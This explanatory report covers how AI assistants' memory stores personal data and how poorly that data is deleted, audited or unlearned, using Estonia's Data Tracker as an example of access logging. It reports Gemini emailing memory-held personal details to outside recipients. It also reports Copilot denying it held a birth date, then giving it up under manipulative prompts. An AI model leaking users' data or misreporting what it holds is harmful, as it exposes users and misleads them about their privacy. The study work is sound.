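| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |

On average, specific questions recovered a larger share of the 83 attributes than the memory page displayed, by 21.2 percentage points. The gap was 31.3 points for ChatGPT and 34.9 for Copilot. Copilot and Gemini displayed none of the attributes. Some hidden attributes were significant, such as one persona's drug use, which ChatGPT revealed but did not show on its memory page.

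Claude's gap was zero, but this does not mean that its page was complete. Let *D* be the set of attributes on the page, *S* the set that specific questions recovered, and *T* the set that turned up by any of the three methods. The reported gap is a difference between two counts:

|*S*| − |*D*| = 21 − 21 = 0

The two sets of 21 need not contain the same attributes. The number of attributes missing from the page is

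|*T*| − |*D*| = 26 − 21 = 5

By this measure, ChatGPT's page displayed 33 attributes and omitted 34. Across all five assistants, the memory pages displayed 86 of the 203 attributes that the researchers found, or 42%. The true totals may be higher, since an assistant could hold attributes that none of the three methods detected.

The general question, which OpenAI suggests to its users, recovered fewer attributes from ChatGPT than the memory page displayed, and only 5 from Claude. The answers also depended on wording. When the researchers asked Copilot specifically for a persona's date of birth, it said it didn't have the date, but it revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt, so users learn little from a denial. The manipulative prompts included claims of urgency and tasks that required the information.

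The researchers repeated the test with new accounts, but had the personas paste in documents that contained phrases like "remember this" and ask for help with the text, such as a summary. Copilot's total rose from 39.8% to 65.1% of the attributes, and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude had saved no identifiers after the ordinary chats but saved half of them after the pasted documents, including email addresses and phone numbers. More of the information became visible, particularly in Copilot, but the average gap between what the page showed and what specific questions revealed grew to 25.5 points.

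The gap may be due to slow deletion rather than a hidden store. The researchers had deleted the chats, but the companies' systems may not yet have finished removing the information derived from them. Users who keep their chats could also find some of the missing attributes by searching their chat history. But even if slow deletion explains the gap, a user who deletes the chats and checks the memory page could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rest is gone.

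### After deleting everything

In the last stage, the researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. Every assistant still gave the true value in some answers. Averaged over both kinds of account and over direct and manipulative questions, the share of answers containing it was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. The table counts attributes rather than answers, so its figures can't be compared with these.

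The averages don't show how much the results varied between assistants and types of account. For accounts with ordinary chats, deleting the saved memory after the chats should have made a large difference to specific questions. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% of answers to 0.6%, but ChatGPT's fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and Copilot's from 24.8% to 23.8%. For accounts with pasted documents, however, Copilot's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The difference between Copilot's two results suggests a fault or a delay in deletion more than a policy of keeping the data.

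Gemini's results suggest that deletion may take time to have its full effect. The option to delete all its memories was unavailable in the final stage, so the researchers followed the same steps they had used earlier to delete only the chats. In the earlier stage, specific questions still produced true values in 10.3% of answers after those steps, but in the final stage they produced none for the accounts with ordinary chats.

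The 48-hour wait may also have been too short for ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. When a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information saved from them for deletion within 30 days. The test therefore can't show whether ChatGPT kept the information permanently or was slow to remove it, perhaps because of leftover copies or summaries. A second round of questions after a month or two would help settle this.

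Lucky guesses are another possible source of error, but they can't explain every case. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed one persona's ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, details a model is unlikely to guess.

### From memory into an email

Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send an email without further help, so the researchers used it to test whether saved information could reach other people. They used accounts that had received the pasted documents and left all the memory in place. If an email included an attribute that didn't appear in the conversation that produced the email, they concluded the attribute came from memory.

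By that standard, Gemini leaked the attribute in 31.9% of cases. It sent 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. It leaked identifiers such as passport numbers in about 10% of cases, much less often than health information and life events.

The experiment shows that such leaks can happen, but not how often they happen to ordinary users, because the accounts contained text designed to trigger saving. It also does not show whether the other four assistants would do better if they could send email. Gemini's results illustrate why an incomplete memory page matters. It had no page after the ordinary chats and displayed nothing for the accounts with pasted documents, so the owner would have had no list to check before letting it write to anyone.

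### How far the results still apply

The study used only two invented people, a small sample, and gave them an improbable number of crises. The researchers tested only free accounts. They had to leave out Mistral AI's assistant because its free version allowed only about 25 messages a day, so they did not test the claim that its list is complete.

The products have also changed. Gemini now has a memory page. In June 2026, OpenAI was just beginning to introduce its new memory system, starting with paying users, so the free ChatGPT accounts may have used the old one for some or all of the test. Anthropic moved its users to the new list of topics around the same time and gave them until 9 September to export what the old version had saved. The test may therefore have measured Claude's old daily summary, in which case the five missing attributes are weak evidence about the current list.

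The exact figures will soon be out of date, but the main result does not depend on them alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its summary is incomplete, Claude can search chats that its topics don't cover, and Gemini can access a user's email and photos. These products store memory separately from the model, but users cannot see all the information the assistant can use about them in one place, and in some cases they cannot see it at all.

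An outsider can only estimate the hidden part by questioning the assistant thousands of times, as the researchers did. An auditor with access to the company's database could compare the stored data with what the memory page shows.

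## Tracing an answer or an access back to a record

Even a complete memory page would not tell the user whether the penicillin note was behind the odd advice about antibiotics. People who call a memory system "auditable" may mean that an overseer can find out any of three things about the note:

1. whether the software read it when the user asked the question
2. whether the software placed it in the context
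3. whether it changed the answer

An access log records who read or changed which entry and when, so it shows whether the software read the note. It may not show whether the note reached the model, because retrieval software can read many entries and pass on only a few. To show that, the log must also include a saved copy of the context. If both records are complete, anyone with access to them can look up what the software read and what the model received.

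Neither record can settle whether the note changed the answer. That takes a with-and-without test like Cahyono's.

### Ten answers with the note and ten without

Suppose an auditor has the saved context from the conversation about the throat infection. The auditor runs the model on it ten times, then removes only the note and runs the model ten more times. Nine of the ten answers avoid penicillin with the note, compared with two of the ten without it.

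Chance could in principle produce this result. If the note made no difference, the 11 answers that avoid penicillin would be scattered at random among the 20 runs. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the probability that at least nine of them would land in the ten runs with the note is

[C(10, 9) × C(10, 2) + C(10, 10) × C(10, 1)] / C(20, 11) = 460 / 167,960 ≈ 0.3%

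Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this probability to about 0.5%. The auditor can be fairly confident that the note affects the answer to this question, but much less certain about the size of the effect. The measured difference is 70 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval of about 27 to 87.

The user, though, is complaining about a single answer. Even without the note, the assistant steers away from penicillin about 20% of the time, perhaps because it is cautious about allergies in general. If the measured rates are exact, at most two of the nine answers would have come out the same way without the note, so the chance that the note caused any particular one of them is at least 7/9, or 78%. That is good evidence for a complaint, but the provider could still dispute it.

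The test also can't show whether the note is true. A user who really was allergic to penicillin could get the same 9 to 2 result, and would want it.

A result of 9 to 9 would be harder to interpret. The note might have no effect, or the context might also contain a summary with an instruction to avoid penicillin, in which case removing either entry alone would change nothing. To rule out the second possibility, the auditor has to remove entries in combination. Ten entries allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so testing each one ten times would take 10,240 answers. In practice, an auditor would probably start by removing everything that mentions medicine.

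Weak effects also take many runs to detect. If an entry raised the share of answers with some fault from 20% to 30%, the auditor would need roughly 300 runs with the entry and 300 without it for a good chance of noticing. All of these runs must use the model that gave the original answer. If the provider has since replaced it, the test measures the new model's behavior, and that model may respond to the entry differently.

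### Asking the assistant which memories it used

Asking the assistant would be much easier, but its reply is more text from the same model, which has no special access to what caused its earlier words. The assistant that Waites questioned was wrong about its own history, and most of the incomplete answers in Cahyono's experiment did not indicate that anything was missing.

Neither experiment asked assistants to list the memories behind an answer. A fair test of such lists would need to check whether the assistant named an entry it never received, using the saved context, and whether it omitted an entry that changed its answer, by comparing answers with and without that entry. If the software compiles the list from its own log instead, the assistant can't invent an entry, but the list shows only what the model received, not which entries affected the answer.

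### How Estonia shows people who looked them up

Logs only help if someone reads them, and Estonia's government has more experience with this than any AI company. Its Data Tracker, which agencies have been joining since 2016, lets people see which public bodies have looked up their personal data. Because the state holds the registers, the tracker provides evidence about logging but little about what happens when people hold their own data.

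Estonian registers exchange data over a shared network called X-Road. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that the Authority supplies a common format for reporting each use of personal data, and each register's owner has to build its own reporting service. The state portal, eesti.ee, displays the reports from different registers in the same way.

*Trust and accountability patterns in digital government* (Pope, 2020) describes the list people see after logging in, which shows the organisation that accessed their data, the date and a reason. Anyone who finds a suspicious entry has to email the agency that requested the data or the one that supplied it. If the reply doesn't satisfy them, they can go to the Data Protection Inspectorate, the national privacy regulator. People can also block access to certain health records, although the service advises against it.

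Sander Randorg, who ran the tracker at the time, told Pope that people were more content when an agency better explained why it had looked at their records. A similar service in India shows numeric codes, such as 800 for invalid biometric data, which few people could interpret without help.

Only a small share of registers have joined the tracker, and joining is still voluntary, according to *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, a July government memorandum by Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026). The work and expense of joining don't explain the low uptake very well. When the justice ministry asked agencies that had joined how much work it took, the answers ranged from 100 to 820 hours, and most called the job neither difficult nor expensive.

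The tracker also generally does not cover private companies. Plantera describes in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* how hackers used a flaw in pharmacy software to steal the data of about 750,000 people, more than half the population. A log of official requests would not have recorded that theft.

### Whether anyone looks

The tracker received about 30,000 visits a month in 2020, according to Pope. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, so at most about 2% of them visited in a given month, and probably fewer, since some people must have visited more than once.

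The known cases of misuse are ordinary snooping. Pope mentions a medical worker who helped a police officer check up on their spouse. Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate gave Plantera the example of a doctor who opens the medical records of a neighbour who isn't a patient. Fines are typically no more than €100. Kirss thinks the deterrent is knowing that the system logs every access and that the person concerned can check the log.

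Luukas Ilves, a former digital policy official who had moved to the security company Guardtime, made this argument more strongly to Pope. He said transparency works even if "only 0.01% of people" actively use it, because public servants know that improper access will come to light.

Arithmetic makes the figure look optimistic. If each person has a 0.01% chance of checking, an official who looks up one stranger runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 at most. An official who looks up 2,000 different people runs a risk of

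1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

that even one of them checks, and that person still has to recognise the entry as improper. The real risk for a snooping spouse or neighbour may be much higher, because people check when they already suspect someone. And if 2% of people check, about 40 of the 2,000 would see the entry. But neither Ilves nor Kirss offers a measurement of how much snooping the tracker prevents, such as a comparison of registers before and after they joined.

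Ilves's argument relied on public servants knowing that "there is auditing", as well as on curious citizens. The National Audit Office of Estonia later found less auditing than this implies. Its *Database access management* (2023) reported that the databases it examined collected and stored logs, but that the institutions did not analyse them systematically or regularly, and that their governing documents did not require them to. They checked the logs only after an incident, a complaint or some other outside prompt.

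The auditors also found that, in two of the five databases, authorised staff had access to more than they should. Broad access can have a practical reason, since a caseworker who has to decide quickly whether someone needs help may not have time to request permission for each record. The auditors accepted this, but said the institution must then prevent and detect misuse in other ways. STAR, the register of social services and benefits, lacked the measures needed to check logs and establish whether queries were justified.

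*Effectiveness of internal controls in the protection of personal data* (2008), a National Audit Office of Estonia report on seven national databases, had already explained that log files must make it possible to determine afterwards who did what, why, when and with which data. Fifteen years later, the institutions had the logs but still weren't reading them routinely. The Information System Authority offers register owners an application for internal auditors to monitor their own organisation's queries, so a lack of software is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

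### The bank data that the tracker did not show

In the summer of 2025, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, announced that state agencies had been obtaining bank data without a proper legal basis. The Chancellor independently checks whether laws and public bodies respect the constitution. According to Via Baltica's *Estonia*, the Financial Intelligence Unit, which fights money laundering, had checked about 2,000 full bank statements, although the law allowed it to see only basic account information. ERR News' *Reform MP* reports tens of thousands of queries by all state agencies in just over a year. The Unit said it had suspended such queries, the justice ministry announced an audit, and four parliamentary committees interrupted the summer recess for a joint session.

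The queries had gone through the enforcement register, which supports debt collection but also carries requests from public bodies to banks and returns the replies automatically.

People could not see these queries in the Data Tracker. Logussov's *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seadus*, the government's memorandum to a September 2025 bill, explains why. The enforcement register only relays queries and replies, and keeps data on them for just 30 days. The agency making a query sends the query's purpose and legal basis to the bank and stores them in its own system, where the register's operators can't see them. Each agency decided whether to connect its system to the tracker.

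So records existed, but the people whose accounts were involved had no practical way to find them. European privacy law entitles them to ask each agency, but they would first have had to suspect something and guess which agency to ask.

It is less clear that a tracker entry would have exposed the problem. An entry naming the Financial Intelligence Unit and giving money laundering as the reason might have worried its reader, but it would not have looked illegal, because the illegality lay in a point of law. Madise (2025) wrote to the justice minister in *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* that the register's regulations listed the data it could carry, but that such a list could not replace permission in an act of parliament to request a bank statement in administrative proceedings. Someone with legal training and a duty to look was far more likely to notice this than an account holder scrolling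 through a list. Still, thousands of visible entries would probably have led somebody to ask the Chancellor or the Inspectorate about them sooner.

Madise wanted the tracker to show queries as fully as possible, with only carefully considered exceptions that clearly follow from law. The September bill would require bodies that use the channel to connect to the tracker from 23 February 2026, though the police and the Internal Security Service would have until 1 October. Logussov lists some broad exceptions. Security agencies would not have to connect the systems they use for security work, and other bodies could delay or withhold an entry where the law allowed it, for example during a criminal investigation. The memorandum names four users of the channel, and three of them are the police and two security agencies, so many queries might remain hidden.

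A government draft law from March would also give some access a firmer legal basis. *Maksukorralduse seaduse ning rahapesu ja terrorismi rahastamise tõkestamise seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026) would state explicitly that the tax authority may demand information covered by bank secrecy. If parliament adopts it, account holders may see tax queries in the tracker that they dislike but can't challenge as unauthorised.

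A broader reform would make the tracker compulsory from 2028 for most registers connected to X-Road. Under *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), a draft from July, people could see queries for three years, unless a register's own rules set a shorter period. Restricted entries would appear once the restriction ended. The Information System Authority would supervise the duty to connect, and the owner of any register that did not connect would have to tell the Authority which exception applied and why.

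Under this draft, the body that requested the data would report the query. The register that released the data could also report it but would not have to. An agency that wanted to hide a query could therefore leave it out, and the person would not find out unless the register had chosen to report it.

The draft also describes the tracker as an overview of queries made through data exchange, so an official who looks someone up inside their own agency's database might not appear in it. RmIT, the finance ministry's IT centre, had argued in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025) that the tracker should cover officials' activity as well as queries over X-Road.

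### What a log of an assistant's memory would need

For an AI assistant, the policy layer could write the log. The assistant requesting the data would then not be reporting on itself, which avoids the weakness in the Estonian draft. But if the assistant can reach old chats or a connected email account by another route, a user could read a log that looks complete and miss an important access, much as Estonians could check the tracker in 2025 without learning about the bank queries.

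Reading the log would also take more work. Someone who sends an assistant 30 messages a day, each of which retrieves ten entries, would generate 300 lines a day, or about 110,000 a year. Pope already thought that data trackers felt like "power user" tools, and asked whether it was enough to make individuals the guardians of their own data. It almost certainly isn't enough with an assistant. A simple program could read the log first and flag, say, a shopping assistant that requests a health entry, but somebody would then have to review what it flags. Experience with the Estonian databases suggests that this person needs an explicit duty to do so on a schedule, because otherwise checks tend to happen only after a complaint.

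An auditor employed by the provider could do the routine work but would struggle to question the provider's own access. In Estonia, the official who made the discovery about bank data worked outside the agencies that had made the queries. An outside auditor would need the same log, including entries for the provider's staff and safety systems. If the provider has good reason to hide some of those entries from the user temporarily, it could adopt the Estonian idea of revealing them later.

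A log detailed enough to trace an answer contains sensitive data. The line "pharmacist's assistant read allergy to penicillin" reveals the supposed allergy to anyone who sees it, and a saved context contains the whole note and the question about the throat infection. The auditor needs this copy of the note for the with-and-without test, but a user who deletes the note may reasonably expect the copy to be deleted too.

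## Correcting and deleting what is stored

A user who has found the penicillin note, and perhaps confirmed that it affects answers about antibiotics, will want to delete or correct it. Deleting the note helps only if the software also deals with anything it has computed from the note, which is the third of the seven conditions.

### Five records and a summary

Suppose the memory store holds five source records about the user:

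1. Allergic to penicillin
2. Takes lisinopril every morning
3. Prefers early appointments
4. Works as a teacher
5. Has a six-year-old son

A background process has combined the first three records into a summary for medical questions: "Takes lisinopril, needs antibiotics outside the amoxicillin family, prefers early appointments." Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. The user now deletes record 1.

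Records 2 to 5 remain, as they should, but so does the summary. A search of the store for "penicillin" finds nothing, so the user has good reason to think the error is gone. The next time they ask about a sore throat, the software retrieves the summary and the assistant steers them away from penicillin as before.

Provenance makes this easy to repair. If the software stored the summary *D* with a list of the records it drew on, it can find every derived record whose list includes record 1 and retire it. It then runs the summarising step, *S*, on the remaining two:

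*D* = *S*(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃)

*D*′ = *S*(*r*₂, *r*₃)

The new summary reads "Takes lisinopril, prefers early appointments." Without the list, the software would have to leave the old summary in place or rebuild every summary in the store.

The chain may be longer than this. Suppose the assistant used the old summary to write a packing list that includes "ask the travel clinic for azithromycin", and saved the list. The list never drew on record 1 directly, but it has to go too. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, covers such chains with a recursive definition. The set to delete along with a message *m* is

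Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every *m*′ that the model wrote with *m* in its context.

The false penicillin note came from the chat about the son's rash. If that chat is still in the user's history, a process that rereads old chats could write the note again. The user therefore has to delete the chat as well, or leave a correction that the process will take into account.

Derived records make up much of what a memory system holds. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which the software wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, consulting its existing memories as it wrote new ones. Few research systems handle deletion well. According to *Always-On Agents*, most of them "forget" by gradually lowering a record's priority, so a query that matches the record closely enough can still retrieve it.

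### Recovering a deleted secret

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how much a model can still reveal after somebody deletes the source record. They invented user profiles, each with a secret code, and ran every profile twice. In the "forget" run, the user mentions the code, the software builds a summary, and the researchers then delete the original message. In the "clean" run, a neutral message takes the place of the one with the code, and everything else stays the same. The researchers then ask the model for the code. Their estimate is

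ΔRec = Rec(forget) − Rec(clean)

where Rec is the share of profiles for which the model gives the exact code. Subtracting the clean runs removes lucky guesses, which Jarin and colleagues could not rule out in their test of commercial products.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced the code in response to a single question in 136 of 200 forget runs and never in the clean runs, so ΔRec was 0.68. ΔRec was 0.64 for a second set of 200 profiles with different kinds of codes and different wording.

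These averages combine two different results. In a quarter of the profiles, the parts of the code were in separate records, and the model never put them together. In the other three quarters of the first set, it gave the code 91% of the time. A further experiment suggests that the model could have assembled the parts if it had known how they fitted together. The memory in that experiment held three labelled parts and the rule for joining them, but no complete copy of the code. Qwen and two other small models, Mistral and Phi-3, reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. When the researchers removed one part, none of the models could give the whole code, but they still revealed each remaining part in at least 66% of cases.

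Retiring or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery of the code to zero. A filter that stopped the assistant from saving the code again left it recoverable, because the summary already contained it.

An auditor could easily have missed all this. In one version of the test, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero because the instructions asked for the answer in a format the scoring program didn't recognise. Yet Mistral's replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases, and Phi-3's in 78.

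The benchmark's design accounts for much of the result. Its deletion step deliberately leaves the summary in place, and the summary is just the text of the records joined together, so the main test largely confirms that a model can repeat what is in its context. The repair works perfectly because the benchmark keeps a complete list of every summary's sources, but a real product's list may have gaps. The models are small and the secrets artificial. The study shows how deletion fails, but it doesn't measure how often it fails in ChatGPT or any other product.

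Model-written summaries leave out more. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in long chat histories and had a model extract the key facts. After deleting the original messages, they could still recover about 20% of the codes through the summaries, roughly as many as when they deleted nothing. The other codes were already lost before the deletion, probably because a random code doesn't look like a key fact. The share could be much higher for information people want to delete, such as an allergy, which does look like a key fact.

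Chen and colleagues tried three repairs: rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, removing the code from every copy, and replacing it with a marker. All three reduced recovery to zero, though they tested deletion on only 50 conversations. The last two also depend on matching the exact text, which is easy with a code but would fail with a phrase like "antibiotics outside the amoxicillin family".

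### What thorough deletion costs

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, applies the recursive definition to whole conversations. Whenever the model writes a reply, the system records which earlier messages were in its context. When the user deletes a message, the system follows these links and deletes every reply that depended on it.

In one test, 100 invented users each shared ten facts and later asked the assistant to forget one. With DeLLM, the assistant answered 2.5% of questions about the forgotten facts correctly, close to the 1% to 2% that a model with no memory got by guessing. An ordinary assistant that kept the whole conversation and was asked to forget still answered at least 96% correctly. DeLLM lost almost nothing that the users wanted to keep.

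A simpler method is to delete every message that resembles the one the user wants gone. In a comparison with 20 of the users, Ohrimenko found that this could reduce correct answers about the facts to be forgotten to 9%, but correct answers about other facts fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required deleting so many messages that only about 26% of answers about the other facts were still correct.

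Tracking provenance can also mean that one deletion requires many others. Most assistants give the model the latest exchange along with each new message. Every reply then depends on the one before it, so by the strict definition, deleting an early message means deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five past messages, chosen for their relevance to the question. On a test of recall from long conversations, this lowered accuracy from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another. A provider could instead follow the links between messages for only a step or two, since a reply about bread recipes probably contains no trace of an allergy that was in the context. However, the provider would then miss some real traces.

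The links cover only text that the software gave to the model. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" but has separately mentioned running beside the Seine, the second message stays, and anyone who reads it can guess the city. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system is about to delete, with the reason for each item, and asking them to confirm. Users could also notice then if something is missing from the list.

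Other copies may remain in places the assistant doesn't use. *Forget the Lineage* points out that deleted rows can stay in unused parts of a database file and that backups keep everything. One memory system, mem0 2.2.1, writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table. If the assistant can't read that table, the copy can't affect its answers. That would be enough for the user with the penicillin note, but not for someone who had pasted in a password, which a thief could still find.

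Some memory systems have no way to carry out a deletion request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested what happens when users ask for deletions in conversation, as most people would. One of the systems, A-MEM, could overwrite a stored note but not delete one. It nearly always replaced information when asked, but kept most of the information that users asked it to delete.

### Deleting something in the middle of a task

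An assistant partway through a job has further copies to correct or delete. They may be in its plan, its summary of earlier steps, or a cache of intermediate calculations that saves the model from processing the same text twice.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, ran 280 scripted sessions in which an agent received a piece of information, such as a home address, and used it. After the researchers deleted the record from the memory store, the information came up again in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the type of task, exactly as often as when they deleted nothing. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work better when they asked only one question afterwards. But when they asked six different questions, including one about what the agent had been told to forget, at least one drew out the information every time.

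In another test, the agent chose between two similar providers after the user withdrew an objection to one. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. When only the memory record was deleted, the agent avoided it every time. Removing the original text from the session but keeping the agent's own summaries reduced this to 80%. The agent never mentioned the objection, so an auditor who searched its replies for the deleted text would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

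Yao and colleagues define successful forgetting by comparison with an agent that never received the information. Suppose a session has *T* steps and the information arrives at step τ. Everything before τ is the same for both agents, so the system can keep it. It then has to rerun the remaining steps without the information, which takes

*T* − τ + 1

steps. If an address arrives at step 36 of 40, the system reruns 5 steps. If it arrives at step 2, the system reruns 39. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method can manage with fewer. Cutting the address out of the cache and keeping the rest doesn't work, because the model has already used it in calculating what follows. When they tried this, the information still came out in up to 93% of sessions.

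Rerunning the later steps removed every leak in the tests and used about a ninth as much computation as a full restart. But the method can't take back an email the agent has already sent, or determine what the user would have typed if the conversation had gone differently. It also doesn't change anything the provider has trained into the model's weights.

### When the old version is still there

Correcting an entry means removing the old version as well as adding a new one. If the system only adds the new version, the store contains both "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin", and a question about antibiotics matches them equally well.

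Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete belonged to. With both versions in the store, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old one was still in the context, which made answers less accurate. Murshed compared two systems that ranked the same entry first for every question. One had overwritten the outdated entries, and the other still returned them, but ranked lower. The smaller of two models answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the first system and 32.7% with the second. The larger model scored 97.9% and 68.4%.

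Adding the year to each entry almost closed the gap for both models. But dates may not always be enough. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Swapping one unrelated statement for an outdated version of the answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. The "new" facts were invented and the "old" ones were often true, so the models may have answered from what they had learned in training. The effect may be weaker for personal facts, such as a user's allergies, because a model hasn't learned those in training.

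A system can avoid the conflict by overwriting the old entry, but then an auditor can't see what the entry used to say. Marking the old entry as invalid preserves the history, but avoids the conflict only if retrieval uses the mark. Graphiti, one of the memory systems that Murshed tested, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions. When Murshed made the search prefer valid entries, this rose to 83.3%.

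Automatic overwriting can also destroy good information. In a method called ERASE, a model checks the stored facts closest to each new one and decides which to keep, rewrite or delete. When a small model made these decisions, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned. Afterwards, 13% of the facts in the test could not be found in any version.

Murshed did not test retractions, in which someone says that an earlier entry was wrong from the start, as the penicillin user needs to do. Dates work well for an athlete who changes teams, because both entries were true in their time. If the software dates the false allergy in the same way, the store will record that the user was allergic until March, and a cautious assistant might still bring it up. A memory system therefore needs to mark entries that were never true differently from those that are no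 longer true.

A correction can also affect entries that provenance doesn't connect to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and then mentions a broken leg. Neither statement is derived from the other, but the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of such cases. When a later message had implicitly changed a fact, the model identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. A user who has corrected the allergy entry but absent-mindedly asks for "something safe for my allergy" might therefore get an answer based on the error.

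Chao and colleagues got better results when the software looked for affected entries as each new message arrived. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

### Whether edits change what the assistant does

Editing an assistant's memory helps control the assistant only if it acts on what it retrieves. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three agents that stored their past work and retrieved similar cases as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, including its mistakes. If the agent then saved the new result, the mistake could spread to later tasks.

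The researchers varied what the agents kept. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the memory contained | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| The examples plus all new results | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| The examples plus only good new results | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus records that had proved unhelpful | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

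For the medical agent, keeping only good results in memory tripled the success rate compared with keeping everything. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from changes to the memory alone.

These gains depended on reliable judgments of which results were good. In the last two rows, the researchers judged the results by comparing them with the known answers. When a language model judged them instead, deleting "unhelpful" records lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%. This is a good reason to let users edit the entries about themselves.

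Records of past tasks differ from facts about a person, and an agent may copy a worked example more readily than it follows a one-line note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test by Mao and colleagues. A user made a claim in one session, and the researchers checked how much the agent relied on it in a new session. Some of the agents' notes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

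In another experiment in the survey, by Shang and colleagues, an agent learned new skills from its earlier ones over several rounds, and some of the early skills were harmful. Removing only the harmful early skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

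## What stays in the model's weights

Rebuilding summaries and deleting old messages cleans up stored text, but it can't undo training. If the provider includes the chat about the son's rash in the training data for its next model, the new weights may carry a trace of the supposed allergy. That trace would remain even after the note, the chat and every summary were deleted. The fourth of the seven conditions therefore requires that the weights have not absorbed the records.

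The argument that a hidden note can't affect an answer assumed that the weights, *w*, were the same with and without the note. Write *T*(*D*) for the weights that training produces from the data *D*, and *r* for the chat about the rash. A user who wants the chat truly gone wants answers from

*f*(*T*(*D* without *r*), *v*, *q*)

and not from *f*(*T*(*D*), *v*, *q*). The certain way to get them is to train the model again from the beginning without the chat, which costs far too much to do for every request.

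### Why facts are hard to remove

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. For each token, the training program adds −ln *p* to a total called the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Suppose the text reads "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio" and the model gives "Ajaccio" (a single token, for simplicity) a probability of 1 in 1,000. The loss grows by −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9. After many such sentences, the model has learned that a place often follows "born in" and that Napoleon's birthplace was Ajaccio. Training stores both the grammar and the fact as small changes to the same weights, so there is no separate entry for Ajaccio that an engineer could delete.

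Models recall a fact more reliably when it appears often in their training data. But ordinary models can also memorise and reveal text that appeared there only a handful of times, as Raeesi and Roed (2026) point out in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*.

Machine unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method reverses training by raising the loss on the text to forget. A refinement also trains the model on text it should remember. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) steers the model away from the unwanted answers in a more controlled way, so it is less likely to wreck the model.

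A common test of these methods, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. In one version, a developer trains a model on all 4,000 answers and then tries to make it forget ten of the authors. For comparison, the developer trains a second model without the answers about those ten. The unlearning succeeds if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models on questions about the ten authors (a *p*-value above 0.05) and the first model still answers other questions well.

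Existing methods for making a model forget don't work well. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) reports that NPO was the strongest of them, but it made the model worse at other questions. The rest either failed to make the model forget or damaged it badly.

Passing the test would be limited reassurance anyway. A *p*-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference, which can happen because the test is too small to detect one. TOFU also gives the developer a complete list of what to forget, whereas a person who asks a company to forget them can't list every document in the training data that mentions them.

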